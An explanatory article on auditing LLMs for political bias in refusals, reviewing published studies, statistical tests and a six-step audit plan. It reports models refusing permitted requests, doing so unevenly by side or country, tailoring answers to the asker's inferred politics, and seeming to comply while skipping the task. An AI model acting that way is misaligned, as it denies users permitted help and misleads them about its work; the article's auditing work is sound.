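Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9%, compared with 5% for Opus 4.1, 3% for Sonnet 4.5 and almost 0% for Grok 4. Two later models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, scored 95% and 96% for even-handedness, according to Anthropic's *Election safeguards update*.

Anthropic ran its own models with their *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. This prompt tells Claude to be politically even-handed. Anthropic ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. It acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the results, so Claude's scores are a better guide to how it behaves on Anthropic's website than inside another company's product.

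None of these figures shows which side a model favours. Anthropic averages the refusal rate over both halves of each pair, and the even-handedness score counts only the pairs where the grader found the answers similarly helpful. The 11% of pairs where GPT-5's answers were uneven could all favour the left, all favour the right, or be evenly split.

Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so others could rerun the test and report refusals for each side separately. Even a low refusal rate can yield enough cases to detect a difference. At 3%, Sonnet 4.5 refused about 81 of 2,700 requests. If each refusal came from a different pair, a split of 50 to 31 between the two sides would give p < 0.05 on McNemar's test, provided the pairs were independent.

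OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A grader scores each answer for five kinds of bias, including declining a political question without a valid reason under OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI found such refusals rare. When its models were biased, they more often gave personal opinions, covered one side more fully or amplified the user's emotional language. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

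However, the paired questions differ in more than their political side. On immigration, the charged liberal question is why the country funds "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one is why it doesn't use the military to make the borders safer. If a model refused one of these more often, the cause could be another difference between the questions rather than their political side. This design is better suited to testing how a model responds to angry users than to comparing its treatment of left and right.

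OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users show signs of political bias. This figure is hard to interpret because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 100 were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, tested newer models in May 2026. They paired subjects with similar roles on opposite sides, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism, and asked each model to argue both for and against each subject. They separately scored whether the model used the same tone and framing for both subjects and how helpful its answers were.

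| Model | Consistency of tone | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The second score, which Phan and colleagues call "Helpfulness Consistency", measures average helpfulness rather than consistency. The grader rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful, and the researchers average the ratings. A model that fully helped one side and half-helped the other would score 75%, the same as a model that averaged 75% on each side. The score can therefore reveal that a model avoids politics altogether, but not that it refuses only one side.

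The low tone scores suggest that a model can answer both requests and still treat the two sides differently. The scores depend on what the grader, GPT-5.5, counts as a difference, although the researchers found that other graders ranked the models in the same order.

### Which models refuse only one side?

In August 2026, Abboud and colleagues published a test of seven *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. They described an imaginary attack by one country on another and asked each model to classify it under international law, rate its severity, or argue for one of the countries. Then they swapped the countries' names. They report one-sided refusals separately. The main test used 600 pairs of prompts per model, covering countries such as Russia and Ukraine or Greece and Turkey. It compares countries rather than political viewpoints, but the design is the same.

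| Model | Requests fully refused | Pairs with only one full refusal | Share of refusals that were one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 22.2% | 18.0% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.1% | 3.8% | 9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 7.9% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10.6% | 12.2% | 58% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. The first three models refused about equally often, but Qwen3.5-122B was almost five times as likely as GPT-OSS-120B to refuse one version of a scenario and accept the other. Qwen3.5-397B refused half as many requests as GPT-OSS-120B but had three times as many one-sided refusals. The other three models almost never refused.

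Some of these differences may come from what the models learned about the countries in training. In 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, the two Qwen models also rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the countries, for example with a reply that the events had not happened. A model trained on accounts of a real war may treat an attack by one side as plausible and the reverse as implausible. When Abboud and colleagues told the models to assume that the stated facts were true, the two Qwen models treated the countries more evenly. A user who asks about the "implausible" version still gets worse help, but the remedy would be to train the model to accept hypothetical scenarios rather than to correct a preference for one country.

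To measure how much answers ordinarily vary, the researchers also reworded only the opening line of some prompts, keeping the countries the same. The average difference between the two answers was 2.5 points on the grader's scale of 0 to 15, compared with 3.8 when the countries were swapped. Much of the apparent bias in a single pair is therefore ordinary variation. This is less of a problem for McNemar's test, because random refusals should occur equally often on both sides of the pairs.

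The figures in the table don't show which country the model declined to discuss, so the one-sided refusals could also fall equally on both countries in each pair. When Abboud and colleagues counted tone and argument as well as refusals, the answers favoured Ukraine over Russia in 176 pairs and Russia over Ukraine in 28. They favoured Israel over Iran by 171 to 22, but that lean shrank when the researchers hid the countries' names from the grader in a smaller sample, so the grader may have caused part of it.

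Amayuelas and colleagues report refusals separately for each side of an argument. They asked 11 models to argue for, argue against and write neutrally about 14 topics in 16 languages. They searched about 74,000 answers for phrases typical of refusals, checked the matches by hand and confirmed 790 refusals. Of these, 42 were refusals of neutral requests. In the rest, the models declined to argue against a proposition 2.86 times as often as they declined to argue for one.

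| Model | Refused to argue for | Refused to argue against | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 107 (4.8%) | 256 (11.4%) | 2.4 |
| Solar-Pro-3 | 61 (2.7%) | 107 (4.8%) | 1.8 |
| Qwen-Plus | 7 (0.3%) | 90 (4.0%) | 12.9 |
| Other eight models | 19 (0.1%) | 101 (0.6%) | 5.3 |
| **All** | **194 (0.8%)** | **554 (2.2%)** | **2.9** |

Three models account for 84% of the refusals, but all eight models that refused more than once declined to argue against propositions more often than they declined to argue for them. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral-Large, never refused.

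"For" and "against" do not correspond consistently to left and right. Requests to argue against "environmental policies" or "gender policies" are usually conservative, but the topics also include "defense operations" and "national identity", which people on the left are more likely to argue against. The models may also be more likely to refuse requests for attacks of any kind, whatever their politics. And an argument against gender equality may be more likely to contain something harmful than an argument for it, in which case the two requests are not equivalent.

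In the same study, the main grader, Gemini 3 Flash, rated 14.5% of pairs as uneven, mostly on gender, immigration and climate change. By its ratings, the imbalance favoured the "for" side 11.5 times as often as the "against" side. The "for" side is usually the left's on those three topics, so the models probably gave left-leaning requests more help there. Four models that almost never refused were also less even-handed on these topics than on the others, so refusals cannot explain the whole pattern.

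The phrase list probably missed some refusals, because a model can decline to write a one-sided essay by offering a balanced overview instead, without using any of the usual refusal phrases. The models hedged more when arguing against a proposition, by 0.43 points on a five-point scale, so counting such evasions as refusals might show a wider gap.

### Does the language of the request matter?

A model that refuses a question in one language may answer it in another. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) asked models to vote yes or no in 48 real Swiss referendums, using the government's official descriptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time when given a short description in German, but 54% of the time in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. When it received the full German text with the arguments on both sides, it refused only 13% of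 the time. More context had the opposite effect on Grok 4.20, which refused 50–73% of the time with the longer French texts but less than 9% with the short ones.

The instructions asked for a single word, so Barmettler counted any answer of several paragraphs as a refusal. Some of Gemini's "refusals" may therefore have been discussions of the proposal, and models may be more likely to write an essay than to cast a vote. Even so, the difference between versions of the same question is so large that a refusal rate measured with short English prompts may be a poor guide to how often models refuse other users.

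Barmettler also used McNemar's test on the votes of models that did answer, comparing languages instead of political sides. After a correction for the number of tests, language made a significant difference for two of eight models, Llama and Mistral.

The language of a prompt affects political fairness directly only if it changes the treatment of one side more than the other. An auditor could check this by sending every pair in several languages and testing whether the split of one-sided refusals between the two sides changes, but the translations would have to be equivalent. In Amayuelas and colleagues' study, independent checks flagged 94 of the 225 translations of stance words such as "supporting" and "opposing", although nobody has yet determined how many of the 94 are wrong.

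### Does it matter who the model thinks is asking?

A request for an essay against gun control specifies the essay's position and also hints at the requester's politics. A model could react to either, so the two prompts in a pair may differ in more than the requested position.

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested how much models' answers to the same question change when only the asker's introduction changes. They gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. On the study's main measure of distance from each party's answers,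 the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left.

The models may have responded from the start as if the asker were on the left. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked them to describe the likely asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of answers. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel rightly treat these replies as evidence of how models respond to the prompt, not as reliable accounts of how the models reach their answers.

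Some of the asymmetry may also arise because a model that already agrees with Democrats on three quarters of the questions has less room to move left than right.

The study measured survey answers, and refusals may behave differently. An auditor could test this by sending each request in four versions, asking for either the conservative or the progressive essay and introducing the user as either a conservative or a progressive. If the model refused the conservative essay equally often whoever asked for it, the refusals would depend on the content. If it refused conservative users more often whatever they asked for, the refusals would depend on the person. Ordinary paired prompts cannot distinguish these two kinds of bias, and a model that tailors its answers to the user could pass an audit and still treat real users unequally.

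### What could a government buyer ask for?

Political neutrality has become an issue in US federal purchasing. An executive order of July 2025 aims to keep "woke" AI systems out of government use. In October, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that it was still unclear how companies could comply.

Whether a model looked neutral would depend heavily on the choice of test. Grok 4 was even-handed in 96% of pairs by Anthropic's measure, while the later Grok 4.3 scored 25.2% for consistency of tone in Phan and colleagues' test. These results don't contradict each other, because they concern different models and different qualities, but a company could choose whichever kind of test made its model look better.

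An agency concerned about refusals could ask each supplier in how many pairs the model refused only the left-leaning request and in how many it refused only the right-leaning one. The agency would also need the prompts, the definition of a refusal and the system prompt, and it should test the model in the configuration its staff will use.

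## How can refusals be compared when the requests are not equivalent?

Paired prompts work only when a request has a fair counterpart on the other side, and many political requests have none. Someone might ask a model how undocumented immigrants can avoid immigration officers, or how volunteers can patrol the border. Each request comes mostly from one side, the two carry different legal risks, and reversing the politics of either produces a request that hardly anyone makes. An auditor who leaves such requests out tests the model only on topics where requests have a fair counterpart.

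The alternative is to study the requests that users actually send. But supporters of different parties may ask for different things, so one group's requests may again be refused more often because more of them break the rules.

### Equal treatment, unequal refusals

Suppose an auditor collects 10,000 requests from supporters of viewpoint X and 10,000 from supporters of viewpoint Y. The model refuses 90% of the requests that break its developer's usage policy and 1% of the rest, whichever group they come from.

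| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that break the policy | 200 | 100 |
| Violating requests refused | 180 | 90 |
| Permitted requests refused | 98 | 99 |
| **All requests refused** | **278** | **189** |

X's supporters get 47% more refusals, yet a paired test of this model would find no gap. Both results are correct because the paired test measures whether the model treats equivalent requests alike, while the traffic count measures whether it refuses one side's supporters more often.

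Equal refusal counts can hide bias, just as equal removal counts can. If the model wrongly refused 1.9% of Y's permitted requests instead of 1%, it would refuse 278 requests from each side, and only a paired test would reveal the double standard.

Traffic counts also depend on what users do after a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured this in the chat logs of 15 models. For about half of the models with precise estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation. On one service, persistent users seem to have retried the refused request instead. If X's supporters retry and Y's give up, there will be more refusals for X even if the model refuses the same number of people on each side. An auditor should therefore count each user's first attempt separately, and treat requests from the same user as related when calculating the margin of error.

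### What do people ask models about politics?

In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) classified the user messages in 4.30 million conversations from three public datasets. Users sought information in 64.7% of the political messages, asked for help with writing in 13.0%, wanted a document processed in 11.8%, and expressed an opinion or argued in 9.4%. The persuasive essays common in paired tests therefore resemble less than a quarter of real political messages.

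Most users don't reveal which political side they are on. In WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to release, 8.2% of the political conversations contained a stated position. The share was 10.6% in LMSYS-Chat, which comes from a site for comparing models, and 27.8% in ShareChat, which consists of conversations that users made public. An auditor can restrict the comparison to people who state a position, but those people may write angrier requests than others on their side. If the auditor instead guesses everyone else's politics from their requests, the guesses may rely on the same features of the requests that caused the refusals.

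People's stated positions leaned mildly left on economics and mildly right on social issues, and the two were only weakly correlated (0.21 to 0.36). "Left" and "right" may therefore be too crude for the comparison, so an auditor could define X and Y separately for each issue.

The mix of requests also changes with events. When the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, the share of American political conversations in which users took a position rose by 8.5 percentage points, and emotionally charged language became more common. Zu found no clear change of this kind outside the United States. A refusal gap measured that week could differ from one measured a month earlier even if nobody had changed the model.

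The share of conversations that count as political depends on the definition. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* puts politics at about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) cites 5.75% for the broader category of conversations that touch on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.01% for requests for a voting recommendation. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about one request for a voting recommendation, too few to show whether a model recommended only one party's candidates and refused to recommend the other's.

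### How the choice of prompts creates or hides a gap

An auditor who writes the prompts, or picks them from logs, also decides how many of them break the policy. Suppose the auditor sends the even-handed model 1,000 requests for each side, chosen because they seem typical, and 100 of X's break the policy but only 20 of Y's do. The model will refuse about 99 of X's requests and 28 of Y's. The 3.5-to-1 gap comes entirely from the auditor's selection. This can happen by accident, for example if the auditor takes X's requests from a forum where people post their most provocative ones.

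Prompts that are too easy can hide unequal treatment. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran 7,664 prompts from ten public test suites through six models. The classic suites for over-refusal, sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous, were close to saturated, so they leave little room to tell current models apart. A model that answers every prompt in a test treats both sides equally on that test, even if it favours one side on harder requests.

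Tests of election rules can have this problem too. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests, based on how people talk to Claude about elections. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, which is one mistake in 600. This is good evidence that the models follow the rules in clear cases. But Anthropic doesn't break the results down by viewpoint, and one mistake is too few to show a political lean.

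When a topic has no direct counterpart, an auditor can at least use the same task for every topic. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) asked models to repeat Wikipedia passages about different social issues. The requests were still not fully comparable. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused because a passage was too long, so a topic with longer passages could look more politically sensitive than it is. GPT-5 often appeared to cooperate without doing the task, for example by offering a paraphrase that left out demeaning language. A count of explicit refusals would miss those answers.

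### Which requests break the policy?

An auditor can separate unequal treatment from unequal rule-breaking by having raters judge every request against the developer's written policy, then comparing false positive and detection rates. In the invented case, correct judgements would give a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 90% for both X and Y, so the difference in violations would explain the whole gap in refusal rates.

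The policy has to be specific enough to apply. Anthropic forbids using Claude for deceptive political campaigns, voter fraud, interference with voting systems, misleading information about voting, and fake digital content meant to influence political debate. Under these rules, a request for a text message telling voters that the polls close at six may be permitted in one state and a violation in another, because polling hours differ. Raters therefore need time to check facts as well as a copy of the rules.

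As with posts, raters should not know who wrote a request or how the enforcer responded, but the wording usually reveals the viewpoint. One option is to replace names, so that "Democrats" becomes "Party A". Abboud and colleagues similarly hid country names from the model that graded their answers. But masking can remove facts that raters need, since a claim that officials miscounted an election may be true of one election and false of another.

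The auditor could show some raters from a politically mixed panel the request with the names masked, and show the rest the original. If the two groups reach different verdicts, experts would have to reread the request to find out whether the names supplied a relevant fact or the raters judged the political sides differently.

### Matching requests on severity

A yes-or-no verdict on whether a request breaks the rules doesn't record how blatant the violation is, which can affect whether a model refuses it. Suppose a model refuses every blatant violation and half of the subtle ones, whichever side they serve. If 160 of X's 200 violations and 60 of Y's 100 are blatant, the model refuses 90% of X's violations and 80% of Y's. Its detection rates differ even though it applies the same standard to both sides.

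The auditor can avoid this by having raters score how much harm a full answer could do, then comparing requests with the same score. Software can produce such scores more cheaply. Kireyev matched conversations using a moderation program's risk score and a numerical summary of the wording. That study compared refused and answered copies of nearly the same request, so the wording could match closely. Matching on wording would be less useful across viewpoints, because the closest match for a request from X will usually be another request from X. The comparison would then depend mostly on the harm score. If the program rates one side's vocabulary as more harmful than it is, matching on its scores will hide the resulting bias.

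In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (September 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues show how uncertain a severity-matched comparison can be. They asked whether Chinese models are especially strict about politics or just cautious in general. They gave four American and four Chinese models 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as election manipulation and press censorship, and 58 non-political ones of similar severity, on subjects such as computer crime.

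| | Political requests refused | Non-political requests refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| American models | 64.7% | 94.3% | −29.6 points |
| Chinese models | 88.8% | 100% | −11.2 points |

Both groups refused political requests less often than other requests, but the drop was 18.4 points smaller for the Chinese models, which suggests that they are especially strict about politics. To test whether the difference could be chance, Liu and colleagues considered all 70 ways of dividing the eight models into two groups of four. About a quarter gave a difference at least as large (p = 0.243), so it could easily be chance. Without GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash, two lenient American models, the difference was −0.9 points.

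The comparison has two further weaknesses. First, the researchers matched the overall severity of the two sets rather than pairing each request with a counterpart, so the sets could still differ in ways that affect refusals. Second, the Chinese models refused every non-political request, so the test could not measure how much more cautious they are in general than the American models. Milder requests could have revealed a difference.

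The same researchers got a much clearer result when they used requests that were identical except for location. The Chinese models refused 86.1% of requests about political activity in China and 24.0% of those about activity in other countries. Where fair pairs like these exist, they are stronger evidence than requests matched by severity.

### Why borderline requests matter most

Like bias in the moderation of posts, a double standard in refusals shows mainly in borderline cases. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 30% of X's borderline but permitted requests and 20% of Y's, and makes no other mistakes. If 2% of each side's requests are borderline but permitted, a random sample of 1,000 requests from each side will include about 20 of them. The model will refuse about six of X's and four of Y's, a gap that chance could easily produce. If the auditor instead collects 500 such requests from each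 side, the model will refuse about 150 of X's and 100 of Y's, a gap that chance would almost never produce.

Oversampling makes the problem look more common than it is. To report what users experience, the auditor has to multiply these rates by 2%, the share of traffic they apply to. After this adjustment, the model wrongly refuses 0.6% of all of X's requests and 0.4% of Y's.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests* kept a candidate prompt if Opus 5, an Anthropic model, refused it in at least one of four tries. This method finds borderline prompts efficiently, but in a fairness audit it could hide bias if the auditor selected prompts with the model under test. Suppose that model refuses each X request 30% of the time and each Y request 10% of the time. Among requests it refused at least once in four tries, the refusal rates in those same tries would be 39% and 29%, so the model would appear to refuse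 X requests only about a third more often than Y requests, rather than three times as often. Auditors can avoid this by selecting requests based on the raters' severity scores or by using a different model to select them.

Comparing refusals also takes more than one response per request. Kireyev found exact duplicates that the same model refused in one conversation and answered in another, because a model's output is partly random. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* collected four new responses to refused prompts outside its most harmful category. A fairness audit should repeat the answered requests as well, since an answer can also be due to chance and is then just as misleading.

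### Does the model refuse requests that it classifies as permitted?

A model may refuse a permitted request because it misclassifies the request as a violation, or it may classify the request correctly and refuse anyway. The auditor can investigate which is happening by asking the model to classify the same requests without carrying them out.

Liu and colleagues tested whether four Chinese models could tell apart two kinds of lawful, non-violent political request. Half of the 216 requests asked for help with mobilizing people, such as organizing a petition, and half asked for something a person could do alone, such as writing an opinion piece. The models were asked to classify each request under two different wordings of the question. Together, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 correctly labelled the solo requests as non-mobilizing 95.2% of the time. The fourth model, Doubao, often refused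 even to classify requests about mobilization in China, so the researchers left it out of the combined result.

The researchers then checked whether the three models had refused the requests that they labelled non-mobilizing.

| Model | Share refused | Refusals among the items it labelled non-mobilizing |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.9% | 15 of 191 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 17.6% | 38 of 216 |
| DeepSeek | 35.1% | 74 of 211 |
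| **All three** | **20.6%** | **127 of 618** |

The totals overstate the amount of evidence. The 618 items include each request twice, once for each wording of the question, so most refusals also appear twice. Each wording alone gives 309 items and 63 or 64 refusals.

Liu and colleagues call the 20.6% figure provisional because it combines labels from a Chinese version of the test with refusals from an English one. They plan to replace it with a figure that uses Chinese for both, and expect the level to change but not the conclusion. The level could change considerably, depending on whether partial or evasive help counts as a refusal. The models gave such help in about 23% of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English.

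The result makes it unlikely that these models refuse solo requests only because they can't distinguish them from mobilization. The refusals may still have followed the developers' own rules. Chinese regulations require providers to restrict content that threatens state power or social stability, and a developer may want its model to refuse some criticism as well as mobilization. To identify mistakes, an auditor should ask the model whether each request breaks the written policy, instead of asking about one feature of the request.

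A model's labels can also share the bias of its refusals. Suppose experts judge that 400 borderline requests from each side are permitted. The model labels 100 of X's and 20 of Y's as violations and refuses all of them, along with 10% of the requests it labels as permitted. By its own labels, it treats the sides equally, since it refuses 10% of permitted requests from each. By the experts' labels, it wrongly refuses 130 of X's requests (32.5%) and 58 of Y's (14.5%). The comparison based on the model's own labels therefore can't replace the experts' judgements, but it helps show the developer what to correct, which in this case is how the model recognizes violations.

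### An audit plan

The auditor should set the rules and definitions before seeing any refusals, and raters should judge the requests before anyone sends them to the model.

| Step | What a gap at this step would show |
|---|---|
| 1. Publish the policy, the definition of a refusal and the size of gap that matters | Nothing yet, but it stops the auditor from choosing a convenient measure later |
| 2. Run paired prompts on topics that have fair counterparts | The model treats equivalent requests differently on those topics |
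| 3. Count refusals in a random sample of real requests | One side's supporters get more refusals, for whatever reason |
| 4. Compare refusals with blind judgements of the same requests | The model makes more mistakes with one side's requests, possibly because they are harder to judge |
| 5. Send severity-matched borderline requests several times each | The model is stricter with one side's requests than with similar ones from the other |
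| 6. Ask the model to classify the same requests | The model departs from its own reading of the policy more often for one side |

If only step 3 shows a gap, one side probably breaks the policy more often, as X does in the invented traffic. A gap that appears in step 4 but disappears in step 5 suggests the sides' requests differ in severity. If a gap remains in step 5, the auditor has good evidence of unequal treatment, unless the raters shared the bias or the requests differed in something nobody scored.

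### How many requests are enough?

Suppose p and q are the true refusal rates for the two sides. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent requests needed from each side is about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

| Kind of request | Refusal rates | Requests needed per side |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 30% and 20% | 290 |
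| Borderline | 25% and 20% | 1,100 |
| Ordinary political | 3% and 2% | 3,800 |
| Ordinary political | 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 |

The lower rates are realistic. On paired political prompts, Phan and colleagues found refusal rates of 1% for GPT-5.5, 3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 10% for Grok 4.3. In general traffic, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS-Chat and under 1% in WildChat were refusals.

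Requests on the same topic tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than independent ones. If each topic has m requests and their results have a correlation of r, the auditor should multiply the sample size n by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With five requests per topic and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the 290 borderline requests per side become about 520. Sending the same request many times makes the estimate for that request more precise, but it can't replace a wider range of requests.

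Finding no significant gap doesn't show that a model is even-handed, because a small sample can miss a large gap. The auditor has to show that any gap is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. Liu and colleagues used such an equivalence test to show that the Chinese models' treatment of foreign and fictional places differed by less than 10 percentage points. If a model refuses 20% of borderline requests from both sides, showing that the gap is under 5 points takes about 1,100 independent requests per side, or about 2,000 with the same allowance for shared topics.

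Public data could supply some of these requests. The three datasets contain about 19,000 political conversations with a stated position, according to Zu's figures. If a tenth of them included a borderline but permitted request, and the two sides were equally represented, there would be about 950 such conversations from each side. That would be enough to detect a difference between refusal rates of 30% and 20%, but not to rule out a 5-point difference.

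These datasets also can't show what happens on a company's own service today. Anthropic acknowledges that public datasets skew towards casual use, and that the analyses laboratories publish often answer the laboratories' own questions. In spring 2026, it let three outside institutions design and run studies of Claude's usage data through a privacy-preserving tool. Step 3 of an audit needs this kind of access, and step 4 would also require letting raters read the requests.
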